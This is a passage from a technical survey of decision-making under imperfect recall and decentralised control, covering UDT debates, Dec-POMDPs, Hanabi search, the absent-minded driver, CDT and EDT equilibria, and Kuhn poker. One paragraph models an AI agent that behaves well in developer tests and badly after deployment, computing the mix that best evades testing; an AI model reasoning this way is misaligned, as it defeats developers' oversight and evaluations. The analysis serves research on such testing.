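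Demski disagreed in the discussion below Slepnev's post. He saw no difficulty in the game with instructions unless Alice thinks that her obeying makes Bob less likely to obey. But disobeying isn't the better choice even if she believes that. If Bob obeys with probability p when Alice does, and with probability q when she doesn't, obeying is worth 100 + 400p, which is at least 100, and disobeying is worth 100q, which is at most 100. The numbered copies have no option that is best whatever they believe.

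Demski was less confident than Slepnev about the $200 game. He thought that UDT1 solves it only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated, and that nothing guarantees an agent will believe this. They disagreed partly because Slepnev reasoned in terms of proofs and Demski in terms of probabilities. Slepnev granted that the distinction between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might be less clear in Demski's setting, and said the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

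A defender of UDT1 had tried something like this for the numbered copies in 2010. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both are right. A critic called this cheating, because the defender had worked out the answer first and then given the copies beliefs that led to it. The same trick could make a UDT1 agent do anything, including the worst thing possible.

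The defender replied with three conditions on the agent's beliefs that don't refer to winning. The beliefs must be certain, they must be true, and they must stay true if one copy's output changes while the other's stays fixed. Only beliefs that lead to AB or BA meet these conditions. But combined with UDT1's rule of choosing the best output, the conditions just define a Nash equilibrium, and both equilibria happen to win in Dai's original problem. In the version where AB pays $12 and BA pays $10, beliefs that lead to BA also meet the conditions.

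Even in the original problem, either of two sets of beliefs lets the copies succeed, but they fail if each has a different set. The defender suggested that the agent's builder could choose between the sets, for instance alphabetically. But a builder who does this has chosen a policy for the agent. The critic seems to be right that UDT1 can coordinate if its beliefs already contain a good policy, but that somebody still has to find that policy.

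## A team whose members cannot communicate

The numbered copies each made one choice and had nothing to find out first, but two robots searching a building have to act many times, each on its own evidence, and may be unable to exchange messages. The standard model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defined it as an extension of the POMDP. At each step, every agent picks an act, and the next hidden state depends on all their acts. Each agent then gets a private observation, and the team gets a single shared reward, so no agent has a reason to work against the others. A *joint policy* gives each agent a map from its own past observations to acts. The agents can agree on a joint policy beforehand, but they can't communicate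 once they have started.

### Two agents and one tiger

A common test case puts two agents in front of the tiger's two doors. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) reproduces a specification in which each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears a growl that is as reliable as before and independent of the one the other hears. As before, opening a door resets the game. Neither agent learns what the other heard or did.

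| What the two agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

With one decision each, the agents have 3 × 3 = 9 joint policies. With two decisions, each agent has three decision points (one at the start and one after each possible growl), so each has 27 policies and together they have 27 × 27 = 729 joint policies. For t decisions there are 3^(2(2^t − 1)) joint policies, which is 4,782,969 for three decisions and about 2 × 10^14 for four.

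The best joint policy for three decisions gives both agents the rule that was best for one agent alone (listen twice, then open a door only if the growls agree). It is worth about 5.2.

These counts don't explain why the problem is hard. A single controller that heard both agents' growls and chose both their acts would have 21 decision points over three steps, with nine pairs of acts at each, and therefore about 10^20 policies. That is far more than the team's 4.8 million, but the controller's problem is easier because it is an ordinary POMDP, which can be solved by working backwards through the controller's beliefs.

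### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

Suppose that one agent has heard two growls from the left and has one decision remaining. It is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, which would have settled the matter for an agent on its own. Here the value of each act also depends on what the partner does at the same moment. If the partner does the same thing whatever it has heard, the values are:

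| | Partner opens left | Partner listens | Partner opens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens left | −48 | −98 | −100 |
| Agent listens | −98 | −2 | 6 |
| Agent opens right | −100 | 6 | 18 |

If the partner is going to open the left door, the agent should open it too, even though it is nearly certain that the tiger is there, because the penalty for facing the tiger together is half the penalty for the alternatives.

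The agent doesn't know which column it is in. From the growls it has heard, it can work out that its partner has heard two growls from the left with probability 70%, one from each side with probability 26%, and two from the right with probability 4%. It then needs to know what the partner would do in each case. If the partner follows the three-step rule above, opening the right-hand door is worth about 11 and listening about 4.

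But what the partner should do depends in turn on the agent's policy. A partner that has heard one growl from each side has to allow for the possibility that the agent heard two from the right. The agent knows it didn't, but it still can't work out its partner's best response without settling what it would have done if it had heard two.

The formula for a single decision shows the same thing. If the agents observe x₁ and x₂ and follow tables g₁ and g₂, the team's expected utility is

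Σ p(x₁, x₂) × f(x₁, x₂, g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂))

summed over all pairs of observations. Each entry of g₁ shares a term with every entry of g₂ that might accompany it, so nobody can fill in the tables line by line. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, the probabilities here don't depend on the policy. The entries interact only through the payoff.

### A problem that is provably intractable

Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether two agents have a joint policy worth at least a given amount is NEXP-complete when there are fewer decisions than states. The problem is in NEXP because a computer can check a fully written-out joint policy in exponential time. With a single agent, the computer could explore one branch at a time and reuse its memory, but that doesn't work for two agents because the act chosen in one branch has to fit the acts chosen in others.

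The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a square board can be tiled, given a set of tile types and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The length of the board's side is written in binary, so about 20 digits can describe a board with a trillion squares. This problem is NEXP-complete.

Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a decision problem for two agents who cannot communicate. The process picks two squares at random and gives one to each agent, who must name the tile that lies there. The answers must match if the squares are the same, and obey the puzzle's rules if the squares are neighbours. The team loses 1 for any violation. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so the team can rule out a loss only if both agents answer from the same legal tiling. The best joint policy is therefore worth 0 if a legal tiling exists,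 and less than 0 if not.

The process can't store the two squares, because that would take more than 10^24 states. Instead, it reveals each square's address digit by digit, keeps only one digit of each address, and has the agents repeat the addresses after they have named their tiles. An agent can't tell which of its own digits the process has kept, so any lie risks a penalty. The whole procedure takes 84 steps for the board with a trillion squares.

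The construction depends on the agents being unable to communicate. Allen (2015) explains in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that agents that knew both squares could make up answers that fit each other without having any tiling in mind. The theorem holds even if the two agents' observations together always reveal the exact state of the world. If such agents could pool their observations, planning would take polynomial time.

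NEXP is known to contain problems outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP. Single-agent planning, by contrast, is only presumed to be intractable. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, then no exponential-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP either.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. The tiling game doesn't prove this, since a team that misplaced one tile in a trillion would lose almost nothing on average. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) showed that some bounds hold even for approximate answers. It represented teams as *multi-prover interactive protocols*, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions several powerful provers who can't communicate. A verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning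 one prover, and any claim in NEXP by questioning two, and it catches false claims with high probability. A team can therefore earn much more when the claim is true than when it is false, so even a rough estimate of the best reward would settle the claim.

### Improving one agent's policy at a time

The direct approach is to search the joint policies. *MAA* (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2012) builds them one time step at a time, always extending the one with the highest estimated value. This finds the optimal joint policy, but only for problems with few time steps.

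Another method takes less computation: it holds one agent's policy fixed while improving the other's. An agent whose partner has a fixed policy faces an ordinary POMDP, in which the hidden state includes the partner's history as well as the state of the world. The planner solves that POMDP, then fixes the new policy and improves the partner's, and keeps alternating. The team's expected reward never falls, but the procedure may stop at a poor local optimum, as BA was for the numbered copies.

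*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents get 2 if both choose *a*, 6 if both choose *b*, and −10 if they differ. Suppose each starts by choosing *a* 90% of the time. For the first agent, *a* is then worth 0.8 and *b* is worth −8.4, so it settles on *a*. Its partner does the same, and they stay at 2. If each had started by choosing *a* 10% of the time, they would have reached 6.

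Sinha and colleagues address this by making the agents optimistic at first. Instead of expected reward, each agent maximises (1/λ) log E[e^(λX)], where X is the reward and a larger λ gives more weight to good outcomes. In the example, with λ = 1, a scores 1.9 and b scores 3.7, so the first agent switches to b and its partner follows. The planner gradually lowers λ until the agents are maximising ordinary expected reward. Sinha and colleagues also limit each agent to a few memory states, which keeps the running time polynomial. The method guarantees only a local optimum, but in their tests it was often close to the best known result.

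### A coordinator who hands out rules

Another approach makes backward induction possible again by changing who does the planning. *Designer's Approach*, a chapter of online course notes, traces it to the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen. The planner is an imaginary designer who sees none of the observations and chooses, at each step, a rule for every agent to apply to whatever it has observed. A later version replaces the designer with a coordinator who sees what all the agents see in common. The coordinator might give an agent the rule, or *prescription*, "Open the right-hand door if you have heard two growls from the left, and otherwise listen."

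The coordinator is a single decision maker that forgets nothing, so it can keep a belief about the hidden state and the agents' private observations, and work backwards through its own possible beliefs. Nobody has to act as coordinator during the run, because every agent can do the same calculation and get the same prescriptions, much as copies running UDT1.1 get the same map.

The number of prescriptions makes the problem hard again. In the tiger problem, the only thing both agents observe is the passage of time. The coordinator chooses among 9 pairs of prescriptions at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and about 43 million at the fourth. Multiplying the first three numbers gives 4,782,969, the number of joint policies for three decisions. If each agent learned one step late which growl its partner had heard, only the latest growl would be private, and the coordinator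 would never choose among more than 81 pairs.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that the planner can choose the agents' prescriptions one after another without losing optimality. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, that means choosing twice among 6,561 prescriptions instead of once among 43 million pairs. But by the sixth step, each agent has about 2 × 10^15 prescriptions.

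### Searching during a game of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build five stacks of cards in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give hints from a limited supply. They can also convey information through their moves if they agree on what the moves mean.

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) starts from an agreed policy for all the players, the *blueprint*. In the simplest version of the method, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. The searcher works out which hands it might be holding, given what the others did. It then simulates the rest of the game for each possible move, assuming everyone follows the blueprint afterward, and plays the move with the best average. The resulting policy can't be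 worse than the blueprint, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. With the best learned blueprint for two players, searching this way raised the average score from 24.08 to 24.53.

Search fails if both players do it independently. Each assumes the other is following the blueprint, and so misreads the other's moves. Independent search lowered the average score from 22.99, which the blueprint achieves by itself, to about 14. When the players departed from the blueprint only for a large expected gain, the score rose to 24.18, no better than the 24.21 achieved when only one player searches.

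For both players to search safely, each has to reproduce the other's search. The partner can't see what the searcher sees, so it has to calculate what the searcher would do for every hand the searcher might be looking at. The searcher has to do the same calculations, even for hands it can see its partner doesn't have, because later searches depend on the results. There can be nearly 10 million possible hands, so Lerer and colleagues have the players put off or skip the joint calculation when there are too many. With a limit of 2,000 hands, joint search raised the best blueprint's score to 24.61.

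Even this looks only one move ahead. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) estimates that looking two moves ahead, one for each player, would mean comparing about 20^20 joint policies. Its method instead adjusts the blueprint's neural network during play, and *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the resulting score of 24.62 as the two-player record. The method of Lerer and colleagues also requires exact knowledge of the partner's policy, and *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that it can fail even in small games. That paper's planner, which works on the coordinator's beliefs, finds optimal policies in small games but can't handle one as large as Hanabi.

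### How large a problem planners can solve

Planners can handle many more steps if the policy only has to be close to optimal. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) planned 100 steps of a box-pushing problem and proved that their policy was within about 1% of the best possible. Exact methods manage fewer than 10 steps. Koops and colleagues limited the agents' memory to the last few observations, and derived the upper bound on performance from an easier problem in which the agents periodically learn the true state. Sinha and colleagues also reached 100 steps, on both box pushing and the two-agent tiger problem.

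*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) contains what is probably the largest recent example by number of states, a road network with over 10 million. Two robots cross a five-by-five grid on which 14 roads may be blocked, and a robot learns whether a road is blocked only when it reaches one end of it. Alternating improvement took about 28 minutes and achieved an average reward of 873, against 531 for an earlier planner of the same kind. It is not known how far 873 is from the optimum. The method also works only if nothing is random after the start. The exact method MAA* ran out of memory on a three-by-three grid with about 2,600 states when planning just ten steps.

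Karabulut and Braun made progress on handling many agents. If agents are interchangeable, only the number following each policy matters. With two acts, two possible observations and two decisions, each agent has 8 policies. Twelve such agents have about 69 billion joint policies but only 50,388 combinations of head counts. For a fixed number of decisions, the number of combinations grows polynomially with the number of agents. It still grows very fast with the number of decisions. A third decision gives each agent 128 policies and raises the number of combinations to about 7 × 10^16.

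## The absent-minded driver

A team whose members cannot talk to each other has much in common with one agent who forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) gave the best-known example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar is planning his late-night drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he will have to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

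Both junctions are in the same information set, so a policy has a single entry, the probability p of driving on. Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. Neither gets him home. If he tosses a coin at each junction, he gets home a quarter of the time, and the policy is worth 1.25. In general, a policy is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

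Randomising helps because the driver can meet the same information set twice on one trip, which Piccione and Rubinstein call *absentmindedness*. They show that an agent without absentmindedness always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any randomised one.

### Thinking again at a junction

Choosing a whole policy is easy here because it means choosing one number. The puzzle is whether a driver who reconsiders at a junction will choose the same number he chose in the bar.

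Under the best plan, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, 60% of his arrivals are at the first junction and 40% at the second. Suppose he uses these as his probabilities of being at each junction, and assumes he will follow the plan at the other junction. Exiting is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he drives on from the first junction, he reaches the second, where the plan is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. Driving on is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Neither act is better, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. With any other p, one act is worth more than the other, and he would want to change.

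Piccione and Rubinstein found a conflict because they let the driver choose a new p for the second junction as well as the present one. If he still thinks there is a 60% chance he is at the first junction, a new p is worth 0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p), which peaks at 1.8 when p = 1/3. But judged from the bar, p = 1/3 is worth only 1. The calculation counts a change at the second junction twice, once for a driver at the first junction who expects to make it later, and once for a driver at the second who is making it now. A driver who kept revising his plan this way would be satisfied only with p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the bar.

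The driver can avoid double counting in two consistent ways. He can weight junctions by how often he reaches them and treat his choice as affecting only the one he is at, as in the first calculation. Or he can weight whole trips by their ordinary probabilities and treat his choice as settling what he does at both junctions, which means maximising 4p − 3p² again.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended the first approach, arguing that a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), asking why the driver should regard a change of mind as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later. They said they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox.

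The first approach also has an odd side effect, which Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out. The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on reaching a junction, though he always knew he would reach one. The value rises because trips that reach both junctions count twice, and only those trips have a nonzero payoff.

### Why the best policy passes the test

The first approach combines *causal decision theory* (CDT) with the *self-indication assumption*. CDT evaluates an act by what it causes, and exiting now does not cause the driver to exit anywhere else. The self-indication assumption weights each situation by how often the agent can expect to be in it. Game theorists call a policy that meets this combined standard at every information set a *CDT equilibrium*.

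Piccione and Rubinstein showed that an ex ante optimal policy always passes. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved the same for *memoryless environments*, where an agent may receive many different observations but can respond only to the latest one.

The driver's case shows how the proof works. Raising p by a small amount ε changes the policy's value by about (4 − 6p) × ε. The driver makes 1 + p arrivals per trip on average, and by the junction test, driving on beats exiting by (4 − 6p) / (1 + p) at each arrival. Multiplying these two quantities gives 4 − 6p, the rate at which the policy's value changes with p. In general, if an agent takes one act slightly more often after some observation, the policy's value changes in proportion to the sum, over situations, of the act's advantage times the expected number of visits. The change alters two acts on the same run with a probability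 of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. An optimal policy therefore never uses an act when another does better on the test, because shifting a little probability to the better act would improve the policy.

The theorem also covers some predictors. Suppose the being in counterfactual mugging predicts by running a copy of the agent when the coin lands tails. An agent that faces the demand for $100 cannot tell whether it is the original after heads or the copy after tails, and the two are equally likely. Paying costs $100 in the first case and earns the original $1,000 in the second, for an average gain of $450, the same as before the toss. An updateful agent therefore pays too, as long as the copy cares about the original's money.

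### Bad policies can pass too

The converse of the theorem is false. Change the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving on. A policy is now worth 1 − p + 2p², so the best policy is always to drive on, which is worth 2. But a driver whose policy is always to exit knows he is at the first junction. If he drives on this once, he will exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Always exiting therefore passes the test, although it is worth only half as much as the best policy.

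Driving on with probability ¼ also passes, since exiting and driving on are then both worth 0.8 at a junction. Judged from the bar, this policy is worth 0.875, less than any other.

The weights of 60% and 40% depend on the driver's plan, so he can use the test to check a policy but has to find the policy another way.

The second approach is stricter. A policy passes if the agent couldn't gain by changing everything it does at any one information set, which makes the policy locally optimal. Game theorists call such policies *EDT equilibria*, after evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence of what the agent does in identical situations. The driver has only one information set, so only his best policy passes. With several information sets, a bad policy can pass this test too, as BA did for the numbered copies.

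Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) use a small game in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* to show that the three standards differ. The agent chooses L, C or R at one information set and X or Y at another. If each letter stands for the probability of that act, a policy's expected value is 5LRX + RY.

| Policy | Value | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Ex ante optimal |
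|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that always plays C gains nothing by deviating once, because it needs both an L and an R to earn the 5. It can get both if it changes its probabilities for the whole information set.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

An agent with perfect recall can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of its decision tree. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall. Unlike planning in a POMDP, the problem is hard even when the tree is written out in full.

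Tewolde and colleagues give a short proof that uses no absentmindedness. As in the logic game behind the hardness of POMDPs, chance picks one clause from a list. Here each clause has three variables, which the agent sets one at a time. The agent knows which variable it is setting but not which clause chance picked or what it has already set, and it receives 1 if the clause is true. A policy without randomisation gives each variable one value, so its expected value is the fraction of clauses that those values satisfy. A policy with expected value 1 exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem.

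Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem much easier. An agent that sets every variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, and doing reliably better is hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for any fixed ε below 1/8, it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short of it by at least ε.

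The 2023 paper also connects these problems to polynomials. The value of a policy is always a polynomial in its probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Conversely, any polynomial whose variables are probabilities gives the value of each policy in some decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best policy therefore means maximizing a polynomial, which is hard even with a single information set and at most two decisions per run.

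A CDT equilibrium is a point from which no direction increases the expected payoff to first order, known in optimisation as a *KKT point*. A computer can look for one by repeatedly moving in the direction that increases the payoff fastest. The next table shows how hard each task is for one agent. High precision means the permitted error may be exponentially small in the size of the tree, and moderate precision means it shrinks only polynomially.

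| Task | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, with few acts per information set | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

PLS contains search problems that step-by-step improvement always solves, though it may take exponentially many steps. CLS is a class of smooth problems inside PLS, and complexity theorists believe it is smaller. If the number of acts per information set is unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an EDT equilibrium even to moderate precision, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan showed in 2020 that the exact version of the first task is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE.

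Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal reasoning does take less computation, but partly because more policies satisfy it, including some very bad ones. The advantage disappears if the agent must find the best CDT equilibrium, since it is NP-hard to decide whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given value.

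### When local search is good enough

Some kinds of forgetting leave the problem computationally easy. Before 2025, the largest class of imperfect-recall problems known to be solvable in polynomial time was *A-loss recall*, in which every gap in the agent's memory comes from forgetting its own acts. An agent that knows its policy can often work out what those acts were. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends the polynomial-time result to a larger class that still excludes absentmindedness.

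For other problems, local search often works well in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the global optimum, finished on 28% of them and never on a tree with more than about 100,000 nodes. Local methods, which look only for a CDT equilibrium, handled trees with millions of nodes. On the six problems in the main comparison where Gurobi proved the best value, all the local methods reached it, usually within seconds. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, however, they found policies worth no more than 0.65, while Gurobi found one worth 0.69 before running out of time. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem where every local method they tested ends up arbitrarily far below the optimum.

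One group of their problems concerns an AI agent that developers test in simulation before deploying it, without letting it know which situation it is in. In an example adapted from theirs, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly after deployment, 1 for behaving well, and 0 if it ever behaves badly in a test. The developers run a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. Always behaving badly has an expected payoff of 2 and is a CDT equilibrium, because behaving well just once would lower the payoff to 1.8. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which has an expected payoff of about 2.4, but a local search that starts close to "always behave badly" won't find it.

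Local search has a stronger guarantee in symmetric teams, whose members are interchangeable, share a payoff and all follow the same policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if no small change to the shared policy can raise the payoff, no member can raise it by deviating alone, however large the deviation.

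Two members may still be able to raise the average payoff by changing their choices together. Suppose the copies that earn $10 for choosing different options have no numbers to tell them apart. Their best shared policy is to choose at random, which earns $5 on average. Neither can improve on this alone, but if one switched to A and the other to B, they would get $10. Emmons and colleagues found broad classes of games where randomised policies are unstable in this way.

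The driver is in a similar position if we treat him as two agents who are equally likely to come first, as Itzhak Gilboa proposed. Driving on with probability 2/3 is then an equilibrium worth 4/3. A second equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on, is worth 2, but the driver can't use it because he doesn't know which agent he is. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the shared policy is a good one. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, always exiting satisfies it.

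### What a better memory would be worth

With perfect recall, the driver would take the second exit every time and get 4 instead of 4/3. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines the *value of recall* as the ratio of these two payoffs, which is 3 for the driver. Remembering more can never hurt a single agent, but the paper describes a two-player game where improving one player's memory makes both players lose almost all of their payoff.

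In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked how large the ratio could become if the payoffs were free to vary. The answer helps a designer who must decide what an agent may remember, for example to comply with privacy rules, before knowing how the agent will be used. Even without absentmindedness, deciding whether the ratio can reach a given threshold is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if computers could solve any NP problem in a single step. The corresponding question for an agent that forgets nothing but could learn more about the world is only NP-complete.

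### Can self-locating beliefs always justify the plan?

If an agent that might be a copy has reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, perhaps an agent can always justify its ex ante plan by adopting suitable beliefs about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines whether this holds when other parts of the world can depend on the agent's policy in almost any way, even if no one runs a copy of the agent.

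In one example, Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora, who faces the same choice twice and forgets the first occasion. Dorothea believes that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would stay silent with exactly this probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. She would run six simulations in all, so Dorothea should put probability 1/7 on being the real Dorothea and 6/7 on being a simulation. With these beliefs, her ex ante optimal policy is consistent with causal decision theory.

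Nobody is simulating Dorothea, so it is debatable whether she should believe this. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves. Anyone who thinks Dorothea knows who she is will see these beliefs as a way to reach an answer chosen in advance. The beliefs also don't single out the best policy, since other policies may pass the same test.

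The method works whenever the other parties' behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If the behaviour changes continuously but with sharp corners, a series of simulation models can still approximate it as closely as desired. The method can fail if the behaviour jumps suddenly, as when a predictor rewards exactly those agents whose probability of paying is at least ½. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes causal decision theory agree with the ex ante plan.

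## Kuhn poker: solving a game without listing its strategies

The absent-minded driver's difficulty came from his own memory. Even a poker player who forgets nothing faces another difficulty, that the opponent may work out the player's whole strategy and exploit it. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Harold Kuhn (1950) simplified poker into a game small enough to solve by hand.

Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of three: a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. A player who faces a bet either folds and loses one chip, or calls. The player with the higher card wins one chip from the other if nobody bets, and two if someone calls a bet. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*.

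### Why the jack depends on the king

A first player with the jack can win only by bluffing, which means betting and hoping the opponent folds a queen. Suppose the first player bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability γ, and always checks the queen. An opponent who holds the queen and faces a bet loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so calling is better when 2α − 2γ > −α − γ, or α > γ/3. If the first player always bets the king, they can bet up to a third of their jacks before calling becomes the better response, and if they bet the king half the time, the limit falls to a sixth.

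The next table gives the first player's expected result, in chips per hand, against an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best reply. In each row, the first player calls with the queen at whatever rate is best.

| Bets the king | Bets the jack | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| always | never | −1/9 |
| always | 1/3 of the time | −1/18 |
| always | always | −5/18 |
| half the time | 1/6 of the time | −1/18 |
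| half the time | 1/3 of the time | −1/9 |

Bluffing with the jack one time in three is right in the second row and too often in the last, although nothing about the jack has changed. An opponent like this is a policy-dependent environment, because the opponent's reply to the player's bet with the king depends on what the player would have done with the jack.

A player who holds the jack can't work out how often to bluff from that hand alone, even knowing the opponent's best strategy, which includes calling with the queen a third of the time. If the opponent has the king, a bluff loses two chips. If the opponent has the queen, a bluff loses two chips a third of the time and wins one otherwise, which averages zero. The two cards are equally likely, so a bluff is worth −1 on average, the same as checking and then folding. The driver faced the same kind of tie at his junction. An updateful player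 therefore has no reason to prefer bluffing a third of the time to bluffing every time, but an opponent who adapts can make a player who always bluffs lose heavily.

If the opponent's strategy were fixed, the first player could work backwards through the tree, as the painting owner did, and wouldn't need to randomise.

### Strategies and sequences

The first player has six information sets: an opening decision with each of the three cards, and a reply with each card if the opponent bets after a check. With two possible actions at each, the player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomisation. A first player who opens with a bet never has to reply, so some of these strategies always lead to the same play, and merging them leaves 27. The second player also has 64 pure strategies, none of which can be merged this way.

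Kuhn began with this 27-by-64 table. He threw out strategies that call with the jack or fold the king, then others that these exclusions made pointless, which left an 8-by-4 table.

A shorter description, which doesn't depend on such poker sense, uses sequences. A *sequence* lists the actions a player takes on the way to some point in the game, and the information set where the player takes each one. The first player has four sequences for each card: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. That makes 12 for the three cards, and 13 with the empty sequence, in which the player hasn't acted yet. The second player also has 13.

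The difference is small with three cards, but it grows quickly if the deck has more ranks:

| Cards, all of different rank | Points in the game tree | Sequences per player | Pure strategies per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 13 | 64 |
| 13 | 1,405 | 53 | about 67 million |
| 52 | 23,869 | 209 | about 2 × 10³¹ |

Each extra card gives a player four more sequences but multiplies the number of strategies by four. A player with perfect recall never has more sequences than the tree has nodes. Merging equivalent strategies doesn't generally prevent exponential growth. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel gives a family of trees where the number of merged strategies still grows exponentially in the square root of the size of the tree.

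### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomise in two ways. With a *mixed strategy*, the player picks a whole strategy at random before the game and then follows it. With a *behaviour strategy*, the player randomises separately at each information set. Mixed strategies seem more powerful because they can correlate the player's choices at different information sets.

Kuhn's solution for the second player shows why the links may not matter. The only choices left open are whether to bluff with the jack after a check and whether to call a bet with the queen. One optimal mixture gives probability 1/3 each to doing neither, only bluffing and only calling. Another gives 2/3 to doing neither and 1/3 to doing both. Both mixtures bluff a third of the time with the jack and call a third of the time with the queen, and they produce the same play because nobody holds both cards in the same hand. For the first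 player, Kuhn found 12 basic optimal mixtures, which can be combined to give all the others. All of these mixtures lie on a single line when they are described by what the player does at each information set.

In 1953, Kuhn proved the general result that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, which reaches each point of the tree with the same probability whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that the converse also holds, though most textbooks leave it out. If every mixed strategy has such an equivalent, the player has perfect recall.

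Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, gives a short proof that also shows how to convert a mixed strategy into probabilities for each act. Suppose a first player's mixed strategy with the king is to bet with probability 0.6, check then call with probability 0.3, and check then fold with probability 0.1. The player then checks with probability 0.4 and, if the opponent bets after the check, calls with probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, the original probability of checking then calling. Each step divides the probability of a sequence of the player's acts by the probability of the sequence one act shorter. This works because, with perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own acts leads to any given information set.

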